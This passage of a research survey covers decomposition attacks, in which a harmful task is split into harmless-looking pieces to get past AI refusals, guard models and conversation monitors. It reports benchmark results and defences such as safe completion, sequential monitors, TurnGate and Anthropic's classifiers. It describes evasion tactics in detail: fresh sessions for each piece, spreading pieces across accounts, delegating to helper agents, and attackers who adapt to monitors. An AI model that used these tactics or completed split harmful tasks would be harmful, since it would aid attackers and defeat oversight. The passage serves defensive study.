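When an attacker puts each piece in a new conversation, $\tau_t$ contains only that piece. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows how much difference this makes. Its benchmark, DecompBench, appeared in June 2026, and newer models have since been added. It contains 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with audit records, committing financial crime and stealing data, for agents working in a simulated company with databases, shared files and messaging.

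A language model split each task into six pieces on average. Three guard models, which classify requests as safe or unsafe, checked each piece separately and rated about 97% of them benign. The researchers then gave seven agents either the whole task or the pieces in order, clearing the conversation after every piece as if each had come from a different account. Only the agent's changes to files, databases and other services carried over.

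The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3-Coder-30B. The first six models behaved similarly, but Qwen, a small open-weight model, refused much less from the start.

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a refusal, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Tasks with a refusal, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Attack success, six agents | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
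| Attack success, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent refuses any of its pieces. With six pieces per task, the six agents' refusal rates work out to only about 1 to 3% of individual pieces. Liao and colleagues found a similar rate when they asked chat models neutral-sounding questions.

Split attacks usually failed because the agent made a mistake. Refusals accounted for between 3% and 32% of the failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the split attacks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' records and attributed this difference to overthinking. If they are right, it is not a benefit of newer safety training, and it could disappear as the models become more reliable.

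The benchmark is less informative about uplift. To show that the tasks were hard, the researchers gave them to a small Llama model that does not refuse requests, and it completed none. But they gave it only whole tasks, so we do not know how many it could have completed in pieces. Qwen3-Coder-30B and GLM-5.3 are open-weight, and an attacker who can run them privately may not need a closed model for many of these tasks.

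The results show that strong refusal of a complete task carries over poorly to its parts. TRACE or ShallowDefend might restore a little of that refusal when a part leads the agent to a file that reveals earlier work. Otherwise, the model would have to judge each part by itself. In training, the same database query would be labeled "harmful" in one example and "honest" in another, so the model could do no better than base its decision on the share of attackers among everyone who sends that query. For most routine queries, that share is close to zero, so the model should help.

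## Training a model to say less

When a request gives no clue to its purpose, a model can't tell attackers from honest users, but it can give them all the same, less detailed answer. An attacker who needed exact figures may then get only an overview, which will be enough for many honest users.

OpenAI introduced this kind of training with GPT-5 in August 2025 and calls it safe completion. It is part of a wider shift in research, which *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes as a move from bare refusals towards safe answers that explain the problem and suggest alternatives.

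### How safe-completion training works

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of refusal training with two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the first, which read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which sounded slightly more suspicious. When GPT-5 received the first request, it withheld the figures, pointed to the standards for licensed displays and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

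The training has two stages. OpenAI has a written policy for each category of harm, such as wrongdoing or private data, which describes what makes an answer unsafe. In the first stage, the model learns from examples by another model that could read the policy while answering. The examples teach three kinds of response:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless;
- a general answer without operational detail, if only the detail would be dangerous;
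- a refusal with a reason and some alternatives, if no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model gives the answer a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, with 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy and values in between for borderline cases. Another gives it a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The reward is the product

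$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Because OpenAI multiplies the two scores, a very helpful but dangerous answer ($h = 1$, $s = 0$) and a safe but useless one ($h = 0$, $s = 1$) both get a reward of 0. If the scores were added, both would get 1. Suppose that a full answer to a dual-use request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and an overview scores 0.6 and 1. The full answer then gets a reward of 0.1 and the overview 0.6, so training favours the overview.

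OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions for something illegal and now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may therefore describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but may not give a practical guide. It should still refuse a user who reveals harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

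This approach suits dual-use requests better than guessing at intent, because a detailed answer is just as dangerous when the request is reworded as an exercise. But both reward models take only one prompt and one final answer as input. If five answers each make a harmful act slightly easier, all five can get a full safety score. OpenAI could set a stricter limit for each answer, as in Glukhov and colleagues' calculation, where permitting 20 questions meant each reply could contain very little information. Honest users would then lose detail even when they needed only one answer.

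### What the training achieved

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues ran two comparisons on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The controlled comparison used two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in size, data and general ability.

In the controlled comparison, safe completion made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety on harmless and openly malicious requests about the same. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's.

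The safety benefit of the new training is less clear in biology. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the controlled models were equally safe, though the one with the new training was more helpful by about half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was much safer than o3 on the same prompts, and only 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Since the new training didn't improve safety in the controlled comparison, much of GPT-5's advantage in biology may have come from other differences between it and o3.

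A model did most of the grading and judged safety by the same company policies used in training. To check the results, OpenAI had outside reviewers who had not read the policies compare answers to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
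| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grading. They also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

It is harder to tell how much help people with matched benign requests lost because of the training. The automatic grading averaged helpfulness only over safe answers. If o3 gave a licensed technician the exact figures and the grader marked the answer unsafe, that answer would be excluded from o3's average, so GPT-5's vaguer answer would not count as a loss for the technician. The outside reviewers did compare all the answers, but they were not the people who needed them. The gain in helpfulness is therefore most convincing where the alternative was a refusal.

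OpenAI did not test safe completion against decomposition attacks. In Brown and colleagues' experiments with split biology questions, the attacker answered 51% correctly with GPT-5's help and 69% with o3's. This is some indirect evidence that limiting detail helps, although the two models differ in many other ways.

### Later OpenAI models

Safe completion became part of OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to follow instructions except in certain categories that call for refusal or safe completion.

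OpenAI also strengthened refusals in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In its account of the model's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were requests for forbidden help, so the improvement may not extend to harmless-looking pieces of a harmful task.

A different change matters more for decomposition. According to OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, the company trained the model to be more cautious, and across more dual-use requests, with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same request. This could spare most honest users the added caution. It works only if something outside the conversation flags the right people, and an attacker with a new account may have no history to assess. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers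 and later investigation, and has worked on connecting evidence from separate conversations.

### Everyone who might send the same message

Anthropic approaches the problem through *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it wrote partly as training material. The document describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. Because Claude usually can't check what users say about themselves, the constitution suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response for the whole group.

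One of Anthropic's examples is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or want to avoid an accident, and the answer is easy to find, so Claude should probably explain what not to mix. It should be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making the gas. Anthropic writes that responses chosen this way are more like policies than individual decisions, and that this can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

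The constitution gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the reasoning works. Let $q$ be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, $B$ the benefit to each honest sender and $H$ the harm that each attacker could do with it. Answering does more good than harm if

$$(1-q)B > qH.$$

If one sender in 1,000 is an attacker, refusal is better only when the harm per attacker exceeds 999 times the benefit per honest user. Anthropic says Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, but may help with others even if most senders mean harm, because those tasks could do little damage.

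Splitting a task mainly lowers $q$. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a complete task and 100 of them are attackers, so $q$ is 10%. If the attackers switch to a narrower question that 999,900 honest people also ask, $q$ falls to 0.01%, and refusal makes sense only if the harm per attacker is more than 9,999 times the benefit per honest user. Answering one piece may also add less harm than completing the whole task, especially if the answer is in a textbook. A model that followed this guidance perfectly would still answer most pieces and refuse mainly those that few honest people need and that attackers can't easily get elsewhere.

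To prevent the worst harms, Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes refuse to help honest users. For example, Anthropic does not want Claude to give real help towards biological weapons, even to someone who is probably doing vaccine research.

Anthropic also wants Claude to be open about giving less than full help. Claude does not have to explain its reasons, but it should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort. This is fairer to honest users, who then know to look elsewhere. But an attacker also learns which piece is still missing, which makes the limit somewhat easier to work around.

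The constitution says that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse and doesn't need to act as the last line of defence. Anthropic and the businesses that build products on Claude can have their own safeguards. This is a reasonable way to avoid excessive refusals, but it relies on those safeguards to deal with some of the attackers the model lets through. The constitution also describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way.

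### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering the training data of open-weight models and argues that this builds in a safeguard that resists tampering. This is attractive because people who download a model can train away its refusals fairly easily, but if the model never learned the dangerous material, they have to get it from another source.

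Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is in documents that a developer can identify and remove, and much less well when it consists of ordinary facts from many sources. To keep a model from helping with any part of the robot project, for example, a developer would have to remove material on batteries, motors and sensors, which would make the model useless to other engineers too.

Liao and colleagues tested whether a model can piece together instructions that it has never read in full. They took 100 harmless how-to instructions, had a language model break them into separate facts, and added only the facts to a collection of web text. They then trained small models of five widths on the collection. The wider models assigned more probability to the original instructions.

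For comparison, Liao and colleagues used facts from another 100 instructions. Their main text implies that they tested the comparison models on those other instructions, but according to their appendix, they tested all models on the original 100. If the appendix is right, the relevant facts did help, and helped wider models more. If the main text is right, the evidence is weaker, because one set of instructions might have been easier. In either case, the models were tiny, and a model can give a text more probability while still being far from able to produce it on request.

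An attacker doesn't need the model to connect the harmless-looking tasks to the harmful goal. This may be why decomposition still worked when Glukhov and colleagues tried it on a model retrained to forget dangerous knowledge.

### When larger models give more useful pieces

Liao and colleagues' main experiment, from August 2026, compared eight models by how useful their answers to neutral-sounding questions were to an attacker. It used 600 harmful aims in twelve areas, from phishing and exam cheating to biological terrorism. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote five questions for each aim. The model being tested answered each question separately, in one to three sentences. The open-weight model then combined the five answers, with instructions to add nothing of its own.

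Only the answering model changed, so differences between the combined answers should mostly reflect how useful that model's pieces were. For each aim, four language models compared the combined answers from two answering models and chose the one that would help an attacker more. A comparison counted only if at least three of the four agreed.

Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models tended to produce more useful pieces than smaller ones. A separate test, in which the judges scored each combined answer by itself, gave the same broad result. In the table, a score of 0 means a refusal and 1 means the answer was as convincing and specific as the scale allows.

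| Answering model | Questions refused outright | Questions refused in part | Score of combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.960 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.915 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 0.950 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 0.980 |

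In both families, the larger models refused more questions outright but still helped the attacker more, evidently because their better answers more than made up for the extra refusals. But in the agent tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, two of the larger models completed fewer split attacks than smaller models from the same families.

In the direct comparisons, the judges usually found DeepSeek-Chat's combined answers less useful to an attacker than those of the larger Qwen and Gemma models, which fits its higher rate of outright refusal. But DeepSeek-Chat still scored 0.945. If its refusals were random, about 44% of the aims would have lost at least one of their five answers, so the attacker could apparently often succeed without the missing answer.

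In one partial refusal, GPT-5.2 declined to help with a false emergency alert but then explained what makes genuine public warnings credible. Safe-completion training rewards this kind of answer, which is a sensible alternative for an honest user. It also gave the attacker material for a false alert. However, the question still mentioned the false alert openly, so the rewording had not hidden the purpose, and a stricter model could have refused, as DeepSeek-Chat did.

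The scores are too rough to rank the strongest models. Each judge gave the maximum score to between 69% and 90% of the answers, which left little room to tell the best answers apart. When the judges compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, at least three agreed on a winner for 81% of the aims, but all four agreed for only 21%. Their measured agreement was barely above chance. No human experts checked whether the combined answers would work.

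The experiment also did not test asking for the whole task directly, or what the splitting model could have done alone. It therefore compares the models' answers only with one another, and much of the information may have been available without any of them. Some of the aims, such as cheating in an exam, hardly require a strong model.

### How far a model's risk can depart from its training data

Liao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why better models might supply more useful pieces. They imagine a reference model that has learned perfectly from the training data, so it gives each possible answer with exactly the probability the data imply. An attacker asks $k$ permitted questions and combines the answers. Let $R^*$ be the probability that the combined result is harmful when the reference model answers, and $R$ the same probability when the real model answers.

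The excess loss $\Delta$ measures how far the real model's answers are from the reference answers, on average per question. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference probabilities to the real ones. If the questions all come from the same distribution, then

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, the model answers each question separately, so the divergences add up to at most $k\Delta$. Second, combining the answers can't increase the total divergence, because the combination depends only on the answers. Third, if two distributions have divergence $D$, the probabilities they give to any outcome differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality.

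With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01, the bound is $\sqrt{0.025}$, or about 0.16. If the reference model would give a harmful result 60% of the time, the real model must give one between about 44% and 76% of the time. As training reduces the excess loss, this range narrows around 60%.

The bound doesn't show that risk always grows with a model's size. If the training data don't contain the ingredients for a harmful result, $R^*$ is low, and a better model gets closer to that low risk. The argument also assumes that larger models have smaller excess loss on the questions attackers ask.

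In practice, the bound may be too loose to be useful for real models, because $\Delta$ is the excess loss summed over a whole answer. For a 50-token answer, $\Delta = 0.01$ means an excess loss of only 0.0002 per token. If the excess loss were 0.01 per token, $\Delta$ would be 0.5 and the bound would be about 1.1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Safety training can also move a model away from the reference answers on purpose. Suppose the reference model never refuses, and a trained model matches it except that it refuses 10% of these questions at random. The trained model's excess loss is $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.105, so under the bound its risk can differ from $R^*$ by up to 0.51. If an attacker needs all five answers and can't ask again, the chance of getting them falls to 59%, which reduces a reference risk of 60% to about 35%. Every honest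 user who asks one of these questions also has a 10% chance of getting no answer.

If training removes a dangerous detail from every answer, the excess loss can become infinite, and the bound no longer rules out any level of risk. Training can therefore make the pieces less useful to an attacker, but it does so by making the answers less useful to everyone who needs the same detail. Sun and colleagues calculate exactly how much is lost by refusing shared requests when a service can't link the accounts that send them.

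Liao and colleagues' defence instead restores some of the missing context. A small model searches past questions from separate sessions for ones that seem to serve the same aim, and a second model judges them together. The version that caught the most flagged 76% of questions from harmful tasks, but also 9% of those from harmless ones. They present it as an aid to monitoring, because it requires a company to store and search private conversations, and an attacker could still spread the questions over several accounts.

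## A second model that watches one conversation

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and have a second model watch the conversation. This monitor can warn the first model, withhold an answer or end the session. If the monitor reads the same messages as the answering model, it has no more information about the user's purpose, so it has to make better use of what is there.

A second model that watches the conversation may notice harm that the answering model misses. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that models recognise harmful content better when they evaluate it than when they write it. The answering model has to be helpful, and it continues a conversation that already contains its own concessions. Salmani and Lewis suspect that these lead to further concessions. A monitor only has to judge, and it can reconsider the whole conversation after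 every message. When Ma, Xu and colleagues defended two small models with such repeated checks, more than 70% of the attacks could be detected only from the second turn onwards.

### Rereading the requests after each new one

Chen, Joshi and colleagues describe the simplest monitor of this kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (June 2025, later at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026). Whenever the user sends a new request, a small model rereads all the requests so far and decides whether they add up to something harmful. The team gave this model carefully written instructions rather than training it for the job.

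To test the monitor, the team built DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks covering agent tasks, image generation and question answering. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking parts. Against GPT-4o with no monitor, the split attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average.

The conference version reports that the best monitor defended successfully in 93% of cases. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that the team also tried as a monitor. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%, presumably compared with a larger monitor such as o3-mini.

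These savings matter because rereading takes a lot of compute. In a conversation with 30 messages of 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes 3,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything after each message processes 46,500. Only a model that takes little compute to run can reread every conversation this way on a busy service.

An attacker might try to distract the monitor with unrelated requests. Chen and colleagues mixed many random tasks into the attacks, combined this with an automated search for weaknesses, and report that the monitor remained robust. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites the same study as finding that unrelated tasks make attacks harder to recognise. Both can be true if the monitor lost some accuracy but still caught most attacks.

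Chen and colleagues conclude that guarding against these attacks is "surprisingly easy". Whether they are right depends on how many honest users the monitor stops and how much the requests reveal when someone reads them together.

### Measuring when a monitor raises the alarm

Pramod and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared in October 2026, turned part of DecomposedHarm into full agent sessions. They used 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks, with a median of seven requests per harmful task. A Gemma 4 model acted as the agent and simulated the results of its tool calls. In one session, the agent drafted a phishing email, sent it to a company's staff, collected their passwords, logged in to the company's portal and emailed financial data to the attacker.

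Three design choices affect how a monitor performs in such a session:

- **What it sees.** It may read only the latest message, all the user's requests, or the whole session including the agent's actions.
- **How often it looks.** A monitor that gives a score only when a user's message arrives cannot raise the alarm at the moment the agent acts.
- **How suspicious it must be.** The monitors in this benchmark score each step from 1 to 10. A lower threshold for raising the alarm catches more attacks and flags more honest users.

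The benchmark also measures whether the alarm comes at a useful time. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In the phishing session, the window opens when the agent decides to send the email, since an unsent draft harms nobody. It closes when the agent sends the stolen data, because no one can recall the data then.

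Let $f$ be the point at which the monitor first raises the alarm, with $f = \infty$ if it never does, and let $W$ be the harm window. The monitor should

$$\text{maximise } P(f \in W \mid \text{harmful session}) \quad \text{while} \quad P(f < \infty \mid \text{honest session}) \le 0.1.$$

The second condition limits the false positive rate to 10%. Pramod and colleagues prefer this to measures that depend on the proportion of sessions that are attacks, because that proportion is far higher in a benchmark than in a real service.

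The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The researchers chose the best threshold within the 10% limit separately for each column, so the two figures in each row may come from different thresholds.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole session, judging what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
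| The whole session, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that a first pass picked out of the session | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| User and tool messages, with Chen and colleagues' basic instructions | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The first column of figures supports Chen and colleagues, because their basic instructions caught 94% of the attacks on a different model. Small monitors also did well when Pramod and colleagues tried a series of Qwen models. Even one with two billion parameters had at least a 90% chance of ranking a random attack above a random honest session.

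The second column is much lower, almost entirely because the monitors raised the alarm before the window opened. An early alarm still stops the attack, so it is a problem only if honest users take the same early steps. The researchers inspected 21 early alarms. The monitors had often reacted to preparation that was harmless by itself, and in one case nothing harmful had happened at all.

The measure is also rather strict. The monitor that judged the tasks together usually raised the alarm when the user made the request, one message before the agent agreed to it. The measure counts this as early, though there seems to be little reason for a monitor to wait until the agent accepts a request to send a phishing email. When the researchers allowed alarms up to four messages early, the share of well-timed alarms rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared.

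Pramod and colleagues also created versions of the attacks in which the agent refuses the first harmful step. Most monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these sessions. They count these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm. A flag is unnecessary if it only serves to block an answer, but a company investigating the account might still want to know that the user had asked for the harmful step.

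In the benchmark, judging actions also worked better against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions for the agent in something it reads, such as an email. The monitor that judged the agent's actions ranked these attacks above honest sessions 98.5% of the time. The monitor that judged what the tasks added up to did so only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

The same Gemma model wrote all the sessions, so they are less varied than real ones. It had access to the attacker's goal while writing and sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for it. Claude Opus 5 marked where the harm began, and a model from another company chose exactly the same message in 27 of 40 sessions. The main results do not cover attackers who adapt to the monitor. The harmless sessions were ordinary multi-step tasks, so the 10% limit may not hold for users with matched benign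 requests.

### TurnGate: reading the answer before the user does

When a user only asks questions, a monitor may have no tool call to check, and the harm depends on what the model tells the user. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *One Turn Too Late* that the monitor has to read the model's answers. The same five questions may be safe if the model replies with overviews but dangerous if its last reply supplies a missing detail.

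Shen and colleagues' monitor, TurnGate, reads each answer together with the conversation so far, then either delivers it or replaces it with a refusal. It looks for what they call the closure turn, the point where an answer would first give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful aim. Stopping earlier may turn away someone who only wanted an overview, and stopping later is useless because the user already has the information. TurnGate combines well with safe completion because it can let a deliberately general answer through.

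To train TurnGate, the team collected 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, starting from 400 harmful and 400 harmless aims. An automated attacker questioned GPT-5.2. If an answer was unhelpful, the attacker went back and tried another question. It stopped when an evaluator judged that the conversation contained enough to achieve the aim, and that turn was marked as the closure turn. The harmless conversations used much of the same technical vocabulary but served safe purposes.

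TurnGate is a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters. It first learned from examples of the right decision at each turn, and then from rewards. Let $c$ be the closure turn, with $c = \infty$ in an honest conversation. In one version, the reward at turn $t$ is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} u_1 & \text{for delivering an answer before the closure turn,} \\ -p_1 & \text{for delivering the answer at the closure turn,} \\ u_2 & \text{for blocking at the closure turn,} \\ -p_2\,(1 - t/c) & \text{for blocking an attack too early,} \\ -p_3 & \text{for blocking an honest conversation,} \end{cases}$$

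where the $u$'s and $p$'s are positive numbers that the developer chooses. If the closure turn is the fourth, blocking at the third turn costs a quarter of $p_2$ and blocking at the second costs half.

In the next table, an attack counts as missed if the monitor had not blocked anything by the closure turn.

| Monitor | Honest conversations blocked | Attacks blocked at the closure turn | Attacks blocked earlier | Attacks missed |
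|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-4B without training | 24.7% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 70.8% |
| Sequential monitor, using GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, one label per conversation | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate after learning from examples | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate after learning from rewards | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

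TurnGate stopped about 82% of the attacks in time, half of them at exactly the right turn. But it also blocked one honest conversation in six, which is far too many for a public service.

The sequential monitor did much worse here than in the other two studies, even with GPT-5.2 as the judge. One reason is probably that the honest conversations resemble the attacks much more closely than the harmless tasks in DecomposedHarm do. The requests in DecomposedHarm may also reveal more about the attacker's aim. In the phishing session, the last request is for the agent to send its findings to an address that begins with "financehacker". A series of chemistry questions need not contain anything so obvious. Split tasks may be easy to defend against when the requests reveal the aim once they are read together, but much harder when a student could have asked the same questions.

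The argument for reading the answers is sound, but the comparison doesn't show how much reading them helps by itself. When GPT-5.2 also read the answers, with different instructions, it missed 78.7% of the attacks, nearly twice as many as in the sequential monitor. The training evidently mattered at least as much as the extra information.

### What the monitor itself has to learn

Without training, the same small Qwen model missed most of the attacks. After training with a single label for each conversation, it missed few, but it blocked most attacks too early and stopped 39% of honest users. The labels marked which conversations were bad but not when they became dangerous. A monitor needs examples that mark the turn where the danger arises, and examples of honest people discussing the same subjects.

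People can supply such labels, but this takes a lot of work. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), human raters who knew the attacker's aim labelled every turn of 2,177 conversations for type and severity of harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote the reasoning behind each label. The team used these examples to train a monitor with only 1.5 billion parameters. The monitor adds a warning to the user's message, and the answering model decides how to respond.

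Without the monitor, three automated attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 83.3% of attempts on average. An untrained version of the monitor reduced this to 79.3%, and the trained version reduced it to 40.7%. The protection varied greatly by attack, with the success rate falling from 88% to 18% for Crescendo but only from 100% to 90% for X-Teaming. The warnings also slightly hindered ordinary use, lowering average performance on a pair of knowledge and mathematics tests by 2.5 points.

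Training on one subject carries over only partly to another. When Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of the attacks. When they trained it on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, it missed 41.2% and blocked 26.1% of honest conversations. Training and testing on the same subject gave better results. The monitor missed 11.8% of attacks and blocked 2.6% of honest conversations in chemistry, and missed 20.8% and blocked 7.1% in cybersecurity. Even the 2.6% is more than the 1% that Sun and colleagues allow for matched benign requests. Separate monitors for separate subjects may therefore work better than one for everything, though a developer would need suitable training data for each.

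The monitor also needs to be trained against attackers who adapt to it. In another test, an automated attacker could change its questions after TurnGate blocked an answer. It achieved 26% of its aims after one round of five attempts, and nearly 68% after five rounds. The other monitors in this test did worse, but a 68% success rate would probably still be enough for a determined attacker.

### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons of mass destruction

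A company that answers millions of questions needs a monitor that costs little and rarely interrupts honest users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic designed to meet these needs. It monitors for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" in the name is a written set of rules about such content, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples. It is separate from Claude's Constitution.

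An earlier version had one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer. The new version evaluates the answer in the context of the conversation, because some answers look harmless without the question. It checks the text while the model is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway through, whereas TurnGate has to wait for the complete answer.

The checking has two stages:

1. A linear probe watches every exchange. While Claude writes, it computes large sets of numbers that represent the text internally. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers at each token and turns it into a probability of harm, averaged over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. Because Claude has already done the expensive computation, the probe adds almost no cost.
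2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

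The probe's false alarms also do little harm, because they send an exchange to the second stage without refusing it. In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it judged the traffic without acting on it. Of every 100,000 queries, the probe passed on about 5,500, and the whole system would have refused about 50. Running a single large classifier on every exchange would have taken roughly 40 times as much computation.

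This refusal rate of 0.05% is lower than the 0.38% Anthropic earlier reported for the older design. But the older design's rate was only 0.073% in the new paper's comparison, so the new structure probably accounts for a small part of the improvement.

The average refusal rate over all traffic is also a poor guide to how often the people most likely to be affected will be refused. Most users never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals. If one query in 1,000 concerned these subjects and all the refusals fell on those queries, half of them would be refused. The true share may be much lower, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, so a virologist should expect more than one refusal in 2,000 queries.

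The system held up well against jailbreaks. People made roughly 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found one method that worked on more than five of the questions, which counted as a serious weakness, and none that worked on all eight. Specialists outside this programme had completely broken an earlier two-stage version, using considerable effort and automated tools.

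Each of the eight questions asked for something dangerous, so the tests show that the system can recognise a dangerous exchange, but not how it would treat a series of answers that its rules permit. The system also does not cover most of the misuse in Anthropic's own reports, such as hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic has other classifiers for cyber misuse, but keeping the refusal rate low is harder there because many more people have honest reasons to ask for the same help.

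### Where the monitor's view ends

All these monitors start afresh when the user opens a new conversation. If the robot builder uses a separate chat for each question, a sequential monitor has only one question to review each time. TurnGate is meant to detect the answer that would give the user enough information to complete the plan, but it may never do so if each chat contains only one piece.

Agents that delegate work raise the same problem. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a lead agent gives each piece of a task to a different helper, a monitor that watches the helpers separately can judge only the pieces. They recommend watching the lead agent, whose record contains every instruction it sent. This could work against groups such as GTG-10007, which used an AI agent to direct the others, if the lead agent runs on the company's service. When the attacker's own software or an open-weight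 model divides the work, the company never receives that record.

The company then has to reconnect the conversations from its own records, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does for agent sessions. It can do this only if the records show which conversations belong together.

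## A monitor that compares many accounts

When an attacker spreads a task over several accounts, the pieces may still resemble each other. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown et al., May 2026) describes a monitor that uses this resemblance to detect cyberattacks carried out by AI agents. The monitor groups similar requests from all of a service's users and checks whether a group adds up to an attack. It doesn't need to know who owns the accounts.

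### Attacks that a one-session monitor misses

To test their monitor, the team first built an attack for it to catch. They gave gpt-oss-120b ten hard exercises from Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking competitions, and it solved none of them alone. It then directed agents running on the stronger GPT-5.2, without giving them the full goal. Together they solved 36.7% of the exercises when the tasks were disguised as ordinary engineering work and 40.0% when they were not.

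GLM-5, a stronger director, solved 90% of the exercises alone and 90 to 100% when it directed GPT-5.2. As with the biology questions, the uplift is smaller when the attacker already has a capable model.

An ordinary monitor, which read one session at a time, caught the distributed attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. When all the pieces arrived in one session, the monitor usually flagged the attack while the attacker was still gaining access, but when they were spread across sessions, the attacker could complete nearly the whole intrusion before the monitor flagged it.

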